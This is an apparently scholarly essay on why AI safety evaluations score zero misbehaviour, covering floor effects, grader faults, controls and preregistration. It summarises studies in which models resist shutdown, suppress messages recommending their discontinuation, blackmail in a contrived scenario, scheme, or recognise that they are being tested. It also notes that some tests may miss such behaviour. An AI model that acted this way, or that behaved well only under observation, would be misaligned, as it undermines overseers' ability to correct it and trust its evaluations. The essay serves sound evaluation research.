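GELab-Zero's two rows also show how much the choice of cases matters. The harder set leaves out requests that are harmful from the start, because the safe response to those is to stop rather than tap something. GELab-Zero carried on with more than two-thirds of such requests in the main set, which probably explains why it looks so much safer on the harder set.

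Most of the missing actions seem to reflect inability. Across the eight agents, the share of cases with a relevant action correlated at 0.91 with success on ordinary phone tasks. When Tang and colleagues removed the screenshots in a smaller test, the average share of cases without a relevant action rose from 35.3 to 77.0 percent, and unsafe actions fell from 13.0 to 4.1 percent. This made the agents look about three times as safe, but the unsafe share of their relevant actions hardly changed, from about 20 to 18 percent.

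Inability is only part of the explanation. When the instructions gave the agents more freedom to act without asking, Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of cases without a relevant action rose from 30.0 to 46.5 percent, although its abilities were the same. Some actions counted as irrelevant were also sensible, such as asking the user when the reference answer was to press a particular button. A tester can use the three-way count to decide which trials to leave out of the safety rate, but to find out why the agent failed in them, she would need to give it harmless tasks on the same screens.

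### Missing options and misread answers

BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer. An unbiased model should choose the "unknown" option. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran four models inside three agent frameworks, and none of them ever chose it. The code that loaded the questions had left out the answer options, so the models never saw an "unknown" option. Because of this error, the frameworks seemed to make the models far more biased.

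The models had no opportunity to give the right answer, but in a table of scores this looked the same as bias. A tester should be suspicious when twelve combinations of model and framework score exactly zero. Different models rarely get identical scores, whereas a fault in shared code affects them all.

A second fault was in the grader. When a model gave a long answer, the scoring code looked for a capital letter standing alone, and sometimes took the "I" in "I can determine that" for an answer option. On a test of factual recall, the gap between two frameworks fell from 48 percentage points to 15 after Gringras corrected the code.

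Gringras had also planned a robustness analysis that repeated the main comparison with many combinations of statistical choices. It didn't reveal the scoring fault, because changing the statistics can't correct scores based on misread answers. Reading the exact prompts and raw answers revealed both faults.

A test can miss the behaviour even when the original prompt is complete. One of the systems in the study splits each question into parts and passes them to separate calls of the same model, and the answer options reached at most 4 percent of those calls. A tester who inspected only the original prompt would have missed this, so testing an agent requires checking what each part of the system receives.

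### An instrument with no signal

A grader can also work as designed and still be useless on a particular kind of input. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Asjad (2026) studied language models that tidy up the output of decompilers, which turn machine code back into something programmers can read. To test whether the tidied code still did the same thing as the original, Asjad chose codealign, which matches the instructions of two programs.

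Before collecting data, Asjad registered a condition that the checker, codealign, had to give informative results on at least 20 percent of the pairs it could score. It did so on 9.2 percent, or 10 of 109. In one case, it matched all six instructions of a short loop when the compiler hadn't optimised the code, and none when it had, although both versions were correct. Codealign failed the condition, so three of the six hypotheses became untestable. Without the condition, a reader could have taken the low scores for evidence about the language model.

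Relaxing one of codealign's settings raised the share to 19.3 percent, one pair short of the threshold. Asjad reported this but kept the original verdict. The condition revealed the problem, but Asjad would have found it earlier, in an afternoon, by trying the checker on a single heavily optimised program before registration. Asjad recommends that researchers register such a check and report it for the specific inputs they use, because otherwise a true null result looks the same as one from an instrument that never had any signal.

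The study nearly reported another uninformative zero. To test whether the model relied on the way variables connect parts of a program, Asjad tried to break those connections by renaming the variables. The first version of the code renamed each variable consistently, which left every connection intact, and a draft of the paper reported a result based on it. The corrected version preserved 28 percent of the connections, about as many as expected by chance. Researchers who find that a treatment had no effect on a model should therefore measure whether the treatment changed what it was supposed to change.

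Sample size caused a third problem. The registered plan compared five pairs and required a p-value below 0.05. The smallest p-value the test could give, with all five differences going the same way, was 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, so no result could have met the requirement. A tester can find this kind of fault before running anything by calculating the test's result in the most favourable case.

### Baselines and room to move

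Many tests compare how often a behaviour appears before and after a model is changed. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary-looking training data that changes a model's behaviour unexpectedly, such as by making it resist shutdown. They counted an effect only if the model's score after training was above the 95 percent interval for its score before training and at least three responses showed the behaviour. The baseline includes the judge's usual false alarms because the same judge scores both models.

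The three-response rule matters most when the baseline is zero. Ye and colleagues calculated their intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the observed scores. When every score is zero, this gives an interval of zero width, as the standard error formula does, so without the rule a single false alarm would count as an effect.

Requiring three cases helps, but may not be enough if the baseline sample is small. Suppose an untrained model shows no cases in 200 responses, but its true rate is 0.5 percent. A model with the same rate would still show three or more cases in another 200 responses about 8 percent of the time. If the true rate is 1.5 percent, which is also compatible with seeing no cases in 200, this would happen 58 percent of the time. Someone screening thousands of datasets would therefore find many false effects. Sampling the untrained model much more heavily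 would address this.

A baseline of zero also leaves no room for a decrease. A training method that halves deception can't show a benefit on a model that never deceived anyone in the test. Similarly, a score at the ceiling can't show an increase.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to score texts from 0 to 5, with or without a note giving a lower score that an earlier judge had supposedly assigned. Seven of the eight gave lower scores when they saw the note, and the average drop across all eight was about 0.25 points. But many of the texts had already scored close to 5, so their scores had more room to fall than to rise.

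To check whether the ceiling explained the result, Kapetanovic and colleagues looked only at the 60 combinations of model and text that averaged between 3.0 and 4.5 without the note. The note lowered the score in 50 of them, and the average change across the 60 was a drop of 0.23 points. That is nearly as large as the overall drop, so the ceiling can't be the main cause. It may still have contributed, because drops tended to be larger near the top of the scale, although that pattern became uncertain after adjusting for model and task type.

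The same check works for floor effects. A tester who finds that a treatment had no effect on a behaviour can repeat the comparison on prompts where the untreated model sometimes shows the behaviour. If the treatment has an effect there, the earlier null result was probably a floor effect.

### Positive controls and their limits

In a positive control, the tester runs a model known to misbehave through the same prompts, tools and grader used for other models. This tests the whole procedure, whereas planting known bad answers tests only the grader. If the control also scores zero, a zero from any other model is very weak evidence that the model lacks the behaviour.

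A control can also correct the upper bound. If a test registers a share s of the cases that occur, the 3/n bound becomes

3/(n × s).

Suppose human reviewers carefully count 20 cases of misbehaviour in a control, and the test detects 18 of them. The estimated share detected, s, is 90 percent, which raises the upper bound for a clean run of 200 prompts from 1.5 to 1.7 percent. But 18 out of 20 is also compatible with a true share as low as 68 percent, which would raise the bound to 2.2 percent.

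This correction assumes that the test would catch the new model's misbehaviour as easily as the control's, which is often doubtful. The easiest way to make a control is to tell a model to misbehave or train it on examples of misbehaviour. A model told to deceive may lie bluntly in every answer. One that deceives without prompting may do it once in a thousand answers, by leaving an inconvenient fact out of an otherwise helpful reply. A test can catch every blunt lie and still miss most omissions. Failing to catch the control is therefore strong evidence that a test is insensitive, but catching it shows only that the test can detect some misbehaviour.

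Testers can reduce the problem by using several control models whose misbehaviour is progressively harder to detect. One might lie in half of its answers, another in 2 percent, and a third might only omit facts. The subtlest control that the test still catches indicates how sensitive the test is.

Ye and colleagues found 6,575 datasets that could supply more natural controls. The datasets look ordinary, but training on them produces side effects, which cover eight behaviours. Machine learning researchers who had to choose between possible side effects of a dataset were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Ye and colleagues also mention a benchmark of models in which other researchers implanted hidden behaviours to test auditing methods.

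These controls exclude effects too subtle for the judge to detect, because Ye and colleagues kept a dataset only if their judge found the behaviour in at least three responses. A test that uses a similar judge would do well on these controls even if it missed many subtler cases. People who build controls should confirm the behaviour in another way, such as by careful reading or by inspecting the files an agent changed.

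### When the model recognises the test

A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test can pass all these checks, because it is capable of misbehaving and has the opportunity, but produces no misbehaviour for the grader to find. Gringras notes that earlier research found frontier models increasingly distinguish evaluation from deployment. The model that sorted transcripts in OpenAI's study of simulated deployment could reliably tell the two apart.

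A model may know that it is in a test and still behave as it always does, so recognition alone doesn't make a zero false. The tester needs to find out whether the model's behaviour depends on that belief. The obvious check is to compare the rate of misbehaviour on test-like prompts with the rate on realistic ones, but this comparison has little power when both rates are near zero. If a model never misbehaves on test-like prompts but does so on 4 percent of realistic ones, a tester with 200 prompts of each kind has about an 80 percent chance of finding a significant difference, but she has almost no chance if the realistic rate is 0.5 percent.

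A difference can also arise because realistic prompts tend to be longer, messier and about different subjects. A fairer comparison would change only the signs of a test, such as an obviously invented company name. Some models write that they might be in a test, but a model may also detect a test without mentioning it.

Researchers can also make a positive control by training a model to misbehave only when it detects no sign of a test. If that model scores zero, the test's prompts look too artificial to reveal this kind of behaviour. If it misbehaves, the prompts were realistic enough that this model did not recognise the test, though a more capable model might. Test recognition is the hardest cause in the table to rule out, because the model may also recognise the check.

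### A score of 0 out of 200

Suppose a company wants to know whether its office assistant emails confidential documents to outsiders without permission. It gives the assistant 200 tasks, and the grader finds no leaks. The usual upper bound on the leak rate is then 1.5 percent. The company next works through the following checks, starting with those that take the least effort and could invalidate the rest.

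1. **Read the prompts and raw outputs.** In 30 tasks, the confidential document failed to load. She removes them, leaving 170.
2. **Count the opportunities.** In 60 of those, the assistant stopped before it had to decide whether to send anything. That leaves 110.
3. **Test the ability.** She asks the assistant to email harmless documents with the same tools, and it succeeds in 45 of 50 attempts. Inability doesn't explain the zero in the remaining tasks.
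4. **Plant known cases.** She gives the grader 40 transcripts in which an assistant attaches a confidential file, and it flags 32, or 80 percent.
5. **Run a subtler control.** She trains a version of the assistant to paste a confidential paragraph into the message instead of attaching the file. By hand she finds 20 such leaks, of which the grader flagged four.
6. **Make the setting realistic.** She rebuilds 100 situations from real office use and again finds no leaks. With a grader that catches 80 percent of attached files, this result is still compatible with a leak rate of up to 3.7 percent in real use.
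7. **Recalculate the bound.** For attached files, the original test now gives 3/(110 × 0.8), or 3.4 percent of the situations in which the assistant could have leaked something. For pasted paragraphs, it gives about 13 percent.

The company can reasonably conclude that its assistant doesn't often attach confidential files to emails for outsiders. The company knows very little about pasted paragraphs, and a better grader would help more with those than another 200 tasks. The last two checks also don't rule out that the assistant recognised even the rebuilt situations as tests.

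One confirmed leak would show that the true rate isn't zero, but more clean results can only lower the upper bound on that rate. Resolving the wider disagreement about how far to trust such zeros would take a blind trial of the tests. One group could train several dozen models, some clean and others that show a behaviour at rates from 0.1 to 10 percent as a side effect of training. It would measure those rates with very large samples and careful human checks, then give the models to testers who didn't know which were which. The share of affected models that scored zero would show how often such tests miss a behaviour, and the transcripts would show why.

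Even that trial would provide little evidence about models that recognise tests, unless some of the trained models also recognised them. The best evidence about such models would come from checking the zero against their behaviour in real use after release, as OpenAI did with its forecasts.

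## Can a test be changed until the behaviour appears without spoiling the inference?

Even after a tester has fixed the grader and checked for missing opportunities, nearly every model may still score zero. The obvious next step is to make the misbehaviour more tempting until some of it appears. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a treatment triples the odds of deception, she needs roughly 750 to 800 trials in each group, depending on the formula, if the baseline rate is 1 percent, but only about 50 if it is 30 percent.

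A test adjusted until it shows misbehaviour may show only the effect of the adjustments. Some researchers think this has already happened in much of the work on misaligned models. Others think testers can avoid it by being careful about how they tune the test and what they claim afterwards.

### Apes, sign language and contrived scenarios

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and many people took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded his own chimpanzee's sessions in full. The recordings showed that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see.

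Summerfield and colleagues criticise scheming research for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and a clear theory, and describing its results in exaggerated terms. They also object to elaborate scenarios that push a model toward the behaviour under study. In one well-known example, a model blackmails an employee after reading about his affair in an email. The researchers acknowledged that their scenario blocked other ways of reaching the model's goal and put it under strong pressure. The result shows that a model can produce blackmail, but gives little evidence of how often it would do so in a less contrived situation.

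A harmless version of the same scenario would be a useful control. Suppose a model is told to finish its task at all costs and also to shut itself down, and it sometimes ignores the shutdown instruction. Summerfield and colleagues suggest asking a model to recommend one dessert while telling it that another is better. If its responses are inconsistent just as often, the shutdown result may reflect contradictory instructions rather than any wish to survive.

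There is some direct evidence that tuned prompts can produce misbehaviour that ordinary ones don't. Elstner, summarising a study of scheming by AI agents, reports rates near zero in four realistic settings, with a high of 3 percent for one model in one setting. Prompt passages designed to make the agents more independent and goal-directed could raise the rate a great deal, but passages taken from the instructions of real commercial agents rarely did.

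Tuning a scenario until the behaviour appears matters when a tester uses that scenario to estimate how often the behaviour occurs or to explain why, but it matters little if the aim is only to show that a safeguard can fail, since one failure is enough for that.

### The best of twenty versions

Suppose a tester writes 20 versions of a scenario, and the model has a 1 percent chance of misbehaving in any run of any version. She runs each version 50 times and keeps the one with the most misbehaviour. About 85 percent of the time, the version she keeps will show a rate of at least 4 percent, and about a quarter of the time, at least 6 percent.

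Suppose every version included a threat to shut the model down. She removes the threat from a winning version that scored 4 percent and runs it another 50 times. Even if the threat makes no difference, there is a 91 percent chance that the rate will fall and a 60 percent chance that it will fall to zero. She could easily conclude that the model had been acting to protect itself.

This is regression to the mean. An extreme score is usually partly luck, and the luck doesn't repeat. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how far the best of several candidates overstates its true value on average, when the tester has not already used the data for tuning:

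(1 − h²)σκ.

Here σ is the spread of the measured scores, κ is how far the best score typically lies above the average, in units of σ, and h² is the share of the variation that reflects real differences. In the example h² is zero, so the best score's whole lead over the average is noise. If half the variation had been real, about half the lead would remain on a retest.

A tester who tries one change at a time and keeps whatever seems to help has the same problem. A change that truly lowers the rate by one standard error will still look like an improvement in about 16 percent of trials, and in those trials its measured effect will be too high by an average of 1.53 standard errors. After a long series of such changes, her scenario may be no better than the first, even though it seemed to improve at every step.

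The same bias affects leaderboards, where the top model ranks first partly by luck. In one example from *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), the correction for selection is 0.9 percentage points. The standard remedy is to choose on one set of data and measure on another. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, recommend it for prompts that developers have tuned on a benchmark. They freeze a shortlist of prompts, then repeatedly split a separate pool of questions, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them. In their experiments, reporting the winner's score from the tuning data could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped.

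### When fresh data are not enough

Fresh data correct for chance in the first sample, but a scenario's high rate can also come from its exact wording. Suppose one version produces misbehaviour in 10 percent of runs because its phrasing happens to work on this model, while similar versions average 2 percent. A second sample will confirm the 10 percent. If the tester then deletes the threat, the rate may fall to 2 percent, but changing the company's name might have lowered it just as much.

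This is a form of circular analysis, because the tester chose the scenario for showing the behaviour with the threat present, then used the same scenario to estimate how much the threat contributes. Almost any edit to the wording will seem to reduce misbehaviour, since she selected the wording that produced it.

A researcher can check whether any edit to the scenario would lower the rate, not just deleting the threat, by making several irrelevant edits of about the same size. If deleting the threat lowers the rate by 8 points and the irrelevant edits lower it by 7 on average, the threat explains very little of the drop. It is better to tune the scenario with the threat present in some runs and absent in others, which avoids selecting on the threat.

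### A study designed to avoid circular analysis

A team at the UK AI Security Institute, where Summerfield and his co-authors also work, tried that approach on a large scale. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied what they call unsanctioned behaviour, roughly a model acting on its own in ways people would disapprove of. Their first tests typically produced no cases, so they had to change the tests to get any.

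The researchers built 11 environments. In one, an assistant sorts workplace messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, a spam filter can hide a security alert about AI. In a third, a user asks for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the assistant can fail to send it. Language models judged each outcome against a specific written description, which the researchers revised until errors were rare.

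They then varied 12 factors independently of one another in nearly all of the environments. They called six of these strategic, because a model pursuing goals of its own should care about them:

- whether the model has a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicts with people's goals
- whether someone plans to replace or restrict the model
- whether people will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would work
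- whether its written reasoning is private

The six non-strategic factors were instructions to avoid misaligned actions, instructions about acting independently, instructions about how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the name of the tag around the model's reasoning.

While adjusting the environments, the researchers tested each change on randomly chosen models and random combinations of these factors, rather than on the combination most likely to produce misbehaviour. They kept a change if it raised the average rate of misbehaviour, so an environment did not have to work best under a particular combination, such as a threat without a goal conflict.

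They also gave up on measuring how often models misbehave, and studied what raises or lowers the rate. Their statistical model was

log-odds of unsanctioned action = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂,

where b is a starting level for each pair of model and environment, and each c is the effect of one factor. Making an environment more tempting mostly raises b. The researchers were interested in the c terms, which can stay the same while b changes.

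Another reason to study changes in a model's behaviour is that a single rate can't show why the model rarely interferes with its own shutdown. It may have little tendency toward self-preservation, or it may avoid interfering with any process that people have set up. Comparing cases where interference would work with cases where it wouldn't gives more direct evidence about self-preservation.

### What 628,653 samples showed

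Järviniemi and colleagues registered their plan in advance and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. The largest effects on the rate of unsanctioned behaviour came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and people's, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it whether to act independently. Where a stated goal or a goal conflict had a clear effect, it raised the rate in 92 percent of cases.

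To compare the two groups of factors, they measured how much the six strategic factors alone, the other six alone, and all 12 together improved the statistical model's fit. If these improvements were 60, 50 and 100, the strategic factors would contribute 60 alone and 50 when added to the other six. The average of those two contributions is 55, so the strategic share of the total improvement would be 55 percent. The actual share was slightly over half on average, and between 30 and 70 percent for most of the 17 language models with enough data. It showed no clear trend as the language models became more capable.

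More capable models reacted more strongly to goal conflict, but the evidence for this trend is weaker than it looks. The largest effects came from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, especially in the environment with the urgent email. Those models almost never failed to send the email when there was no conflict, and with a baseline failure rate so close to zero, an odds ratio can be very large and imprecise. When there was a conflict, they often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email, which the researchers thought might be a sensible response to a tense situation.

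Whether the unsanctioned action would succeed made little difference to the models' behaviour. This is some evidence that they were not choosing actions mainly for their consequences. However, the clues about success were often subtle, while the text about conflicts and threats could run to several paragraphs.

Tuning did not remove the floor effect in every environment. OpenAI's GPT-5 showed no unsanctioned behaviour in 5,309 samples from ten of the 11 environments, but it did in 30 percent of samples from the other, where a model can leave a wrong automated decision out of a review. The researchers caution that some cases in that environment may reflect confusion about the task. Claude 3.5 Haiku was at the ceiling there, showing the behaviour in 99 percent of samples. A pooled result for all 11 environments therefore depends heavily on the few where each model was at neither the floor nor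 the ceiling.

### How far the precautions go

Tuning a test on random combinations of factors prevents a false effect from appearing just because researchers tuned the test with that factor present. But choosing the redesign with the highest average rate of misbehaviour can still favour environments in which a factor matters a lot. Suppose one redesign produces misbehaviour in 20 percent of runs with a goal conflict and in none without, for an average of 10 percent, while another produces 8 percent either way. A tester choosing by the average will keep the first. The effect of the goal conflict in that redesign is real, but it is larger than in the one she rejected, where there is no effect.

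Järviniemi and colleagues believe their conclusions about the relative size of the effects don't depend much on how they adjusted the environments, but they say it is difficult to assess whether their precautions worked. Changing the names of reasoning tags had very small effects, which is reassuring because an environment that depended on its exact wording might have reacted to that kind of edit. Having a second team repeat the tuning from scratch would be a better test.

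The researchers are more cautious about ordinary use. They optimised the environments to produce unsanctioned behaviour, and several are variations of the same scenario. Some models, especially the Claude 4.5 family, often wrote that they might be in a test. Much of the behaviour was also mild compared with blackmail, so the results may not carry over to serious misconduct. The study addresses the complaints about anecdotes and missing controls well, but the complaint about theory less so, since the researchers acknowledge that they tested no explicit account of how the models make decisions.

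### Items chosen because they scored low

Selection can also distort a redesign that starts from individual items. If a tester picked the items on which a model scored near zero, edited them, and tested again, some of those scores would have risen even without the edits.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared old and new versions of two small models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, with ten attempts per question. It tested whether accuracy on each question changed by more than the noise between attempts would explain. Total accuracy rose by only 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. Yet accuracy reliably improved on 163 of the 454 questions where the old version had scored between 0 and 20 percent, and reliably fell on none of them. It reliably fell on 105 of the 187 questions where the old version had scored between 80 and 100 percent, and reliably improved on none of them.

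The low-scoring questions were almost certain to show no decline. A change had to exceed about 17 points to count as reliable, and the score on a question that the old version got right at most once in ten attempts can't fall that far. Cacioli also had to leave out 52 percent of the questions for the Llama pair and 67 percent for the Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 pair, because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong.

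He attributes the pattern at the two ends partly to regression toward the middle, but he doesn't think regression explains all of the changes. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics while improving in the other three subjects, and Qwen 3 did the same with law. One would not expect regression alone to make each model worse in a different subject. He also shuffled the version labels to see how many reliable changes chance would produce. Llama's number of declines was well above the chance range, but Qwen's was within it.

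Someone redesigning a test can estimate the effect of the edits by leaving a random half of the low-scoring items unedited and rerunning them alongside the edited ones. If the edited items rise from 0 to 12 percent and the unedited ones from 0 to 5 percent, the edits account for about 7 percentage points.

### Redesigning a test

Suppose the company whose office assistant leaked nothing in 200 tasks now wants to know whether urgent deadlines make leaks more likely. The existing tasks are unlikely to show an effect because the score is at the floor.

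Any change to a test should begin with finding out what is wrong with each item. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, gives an example from a set of 18 items. One item gave a model two conflicting instructions and then told it to follow "the previous instruction". The answer key expected a request for clarification. Two models followed one instruction, a third followed the other, and all three were labelled as lacking the ability. Reynolds concluded that the item might be at fault. He left the key alone, because changing it after seeing the models' answers would have fitted the key to them. He passed the item on to a later study, in which reviewers are to judge it without seeing those answers.

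The change should then match the fault. For the office assistant, the choices might be as follows.

| What the company finds | Suitable change | Change to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| The document failed to load | Repair every affected task | Repairing only tasks likely to produce a leak |
| The assistant stopped before it had to decide | Simplify the earlier steps | Telling it to send the document |
| The grader misses pasted text | Improve the grader and check it on known cases | Loosening the grader until it flags something |
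| The assistant has little reason to leak | Make leaking more useful, in several steps | Removing every permitted way to finish the task |
| The tasks look artificial | Rebuild them from real office work | Adding a statement that the situation is real |

Most of the changes in the last column raise the score by asking for the behaviour, forcing it or relabelling it. The fourth row is the hardest to judge because temptation is part of what the company wants to study. An assistant that leaks a file because a colleague needs it today has shown something about its tendencies. But if leaking the file was the only way to finish the task, the result may reflect only the assistant's willingness to complete tasks.

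The company tries its changes on development tasks and several models that it won't use in the final comparison. The software randomizes whether the task in each run has a deadline. The company keeps changes that raise the leak rate across both conditions. It sets a limit in advance on how many versions it will try.

The company also decides in advance what a version must achieve before the real test begins. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, recommends such rules, for example adding context if pilot accuracy is below 20 percent and using harder items from a reserve set if it is above 90 percent. The company might require a leak rate between 5 and 50 percent without a deadline, measured on a new pilot sample. It might also require the test to detect the difference in a control model trained to leak more under deadlines. At a 5 percent baseline, the company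 would need about 170 tasks in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a threefold rise in the odds of a leak. If no version qualifies within the limit, the company should report that and stop.

For the real test, someone who hasn't seen the pilot results writes new tasks to the same specification, and the company runs them on the assistant and other models that it kept out of the tuning. The company also keeps some of the original tasks unchanged, which can show whether the assistant or the grader has changed in the meantime. These tasks can't place the two tests on a common scale while every score on them is zero.

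The comparison is worth running at two or three levels of temptation. If a deadline roughly triples the odds of a leak from baselines of 5, 15 and 30 percent, the company has some reason to expect a similar odds ratio at lower rates. It has no such reason if the ratio shrinks steadily as the baseline falls.

Before collecting the final data, the company freezes and registers the exact prompts, model versions, settings, grader, exclusions and analysis. Vaccaro would also have the company disclose its pilot history, including how many prompts and models it tried. She shows why with a simulation of anchoring, the tendency for estimates to shift toward an irrelevant number. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative across 2,430 reasonable ways of running the experiment, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion by choosing among them.

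If the leak rate then rises from 10 percent without a deadline to 25 percent with one, the company has learned that deadlines triple the odds of a leak in tasks that encourage leaking, but not how often the assistant leaks documents in ordinary work.

### Registering before the model exists

Preregistration is a weaker safeguard in tests of language models than in studies of human subjects. A tester can privately run a released model hundreds of times, find a prompt that produces the behaviour and register it the next day, whereas a psychologist has no data until they recruit participants. Vaccaro quotes economists who doubt that registration is much use when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that such experiments need it more, because it is so easy to try many versions. But readers still have to trust the tester to disclose the pilot runs.

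In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose registering the whole procedure and then running it on the next suitable model to be released. The researcher can tune the procedure freely on current models, but not on the model used for the final test, because it doesn't exist yet. She has to specify in advance what happens if a model gives too many unusable answers, and which models qualify, precisely enough for an outsider to apply the rule.

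They tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models estimated how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, when the true answer was presumably none. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. Across many people, the second day should be lower about half the time. They ran 11 setups, some with leading instructions, on 20 models. A setup counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53 percent of the time.

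Running the same setup on the next model would have blocked 17 of 23 hacks on the reviews and 32 of 44 on the diaries, or 73 percent overall. The researchers also followed their own protocol, registering the experiment in March 2026, six days before xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20. Six of the seven setups that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

The two tasks support the protocol for different reasons. On the diaries, guessing would reach 53 out of 100 about 31 percent of the time, so many of the hacks were probably luck. A setup that had worked on one model worked on the next 27 percent of the time, hardly more than the 24 percent for all valid results. Fresh diaries might have exposed most of these hacks without a new model. On the reviews, a setup that had worked on one model worked on the next 26 percent of the time, compared with an overall rate of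 12 percent. Some setups, such as presenting ten reviews at once, misled several models in a row.

Someone who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of about ten days for the next eligible model. The protocol detected real effects about as often as repeating the test on the same model did. Waiting for a newer model without registering would not have been enough, because four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 setups.

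The protocol's results are harder to interpret when the subject is a model's own behaviour. In the two test tasks, the true answer was the same whichever model did the work, so a result that disappeared was false. If a deadline triples leaks in one model and has no effect in the next, the first result may have come from tuning the test, or the developer may have trained the second model differently. A tester can reduce this doubt by registering several future models from different developers and rerunning the original model on new tasks at the same time.

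The next model may also never leak, which would bring back the floor effect. The registration should therefore include the entry criteria, so that a model with no leaks in either condition counts as untested.

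## What may still be said of the old result?

The old result stays on record after a better test is built, and it may already have been published or used in a release decision. Suppose a tester preregistered a comparison, found almost no cases in either group, and reported no significant difference. Later she discovers what was wrong with the test. Some researchers would have her keep the conclusion from the planned analysis and use the discovery only to design the next test. Others would let her re-score the stored outputs and revise her conclusion.

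### The case for keeping the planned verdict

*HARKing* (1998), by the psychologist Norbert Kerr, describes the danger of revising. The title stands for "hypothesizing after the results are known", which Kerr defined as presenting a hypothesis based on the results as if it had come before them.

Re-scoring a language model's stored answers takes little effort, so a tester can try many scoring rules. Suppose she has ten reasonable ones, each with a 5 percent chance of showing an effect that isn't real. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one shows a false effect is about 40 percent. A reader who sees only that result can't tell how many other rules she tried. For this reason, *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies* warns that the evidence for patterns found by searching is often much weaker than it looks.

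If a researcher accepts every significant result but re-scores every non-significant one with a second, equally sound rule, her false positive rate rises from 5 to 9.75 percent. She may have a good reason each time and never notice the pattern. Wagenmakers, Dutilh and Sarafoglou (2018), in *The Creativity-Verification Cycle in Psychological Science*, defend preregistration because hindsight and confirmation bias can lead researchers to adjust an analysis without realising it. They also value exploration, but want a separate test to follow it.

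### The case for revising it

Rubin (2019), in *The Costs of HARKing*, argues that it doesn't matter when a researcher thought of a hypothesis, as long as the reasons for it don't depend on the result. In his example, a researcher finds that students who ate an apple every day were in a better mood. She then learns from earlier work that vitamin C improves mood and that apples are rich in it. Readers can use the earlier work alone to judge how plausible it is that apples improve mood, then raise their estimate because of the new result. The order in which she worked doesn't mislead them, because they count the result only once.

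The argument applies to many faults in model tests. If a grader can't read numbers that contain commas, its marks are wrong whatever the model scored, and anyone can confirm this from the code. Keeping the old verdict would then preserve a known mistake. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* also argues that statistical inference can be valid without preregistration.

Kerr had considered a similar argument and rejected it, because people who know a result may be unable to work out what they would have believed without it. Rubin replies that hindsight may bias private beliefs, but that readers can check published reasons. This answers only part of the objection, because readers can check the reasons for the re-score they are shown but not how many others the tester tried and dropped. Rubin's argument is therefore convincing when a grader did not follow its written rule, since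 there is only one obvious repair, but much less convincing when a tester could have chosen among ten defensible scores.

Even Rubin, in *When Does HARKing Hurt?* (2017), accepted dropping the original hypothesis only if the study had tested it poorly and it had no bearing on the conclusions. A hypothesis tested at the floor meets the first condition but usually not the second, because it is often what readers most want to know about.

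### Nine completions among 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 had internet access without language models. The other 77 had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters.

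The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. They got goals but had to find the methods themselves. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

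Five people in the internet group and four in the language model group completed all three. Two more completions would have put the language model group ahead. The researchers had planned for far more completions. The 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records whom Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* had also predicted far more.

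| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The plan's estimate was furthest off for DNA assembly, where the expected success rate in the internet group was 58.5 percent and the actual rate was only 18 percent. Requiring success on all three tasks then pushed the score close to the floor, much as exact-match marking does for a long answer.

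With five completions in the internet group, the other group would have needed at least 13, or 17 percent, for a significant result. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. Even these figures seem too high for the exact test they used, because tripled odds would produce about 13 completions on average, barely enough for significance.

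### What the main result rules out

Hong and colleagues' finding of no significant difference should stand. They chose the outcome before the trial, and nobody has shown that they counted it wrongly. They lowered the amount of virus required for success and switched to a statistical test better suited to small counts, but they did both before learning who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the changes to favour either group.

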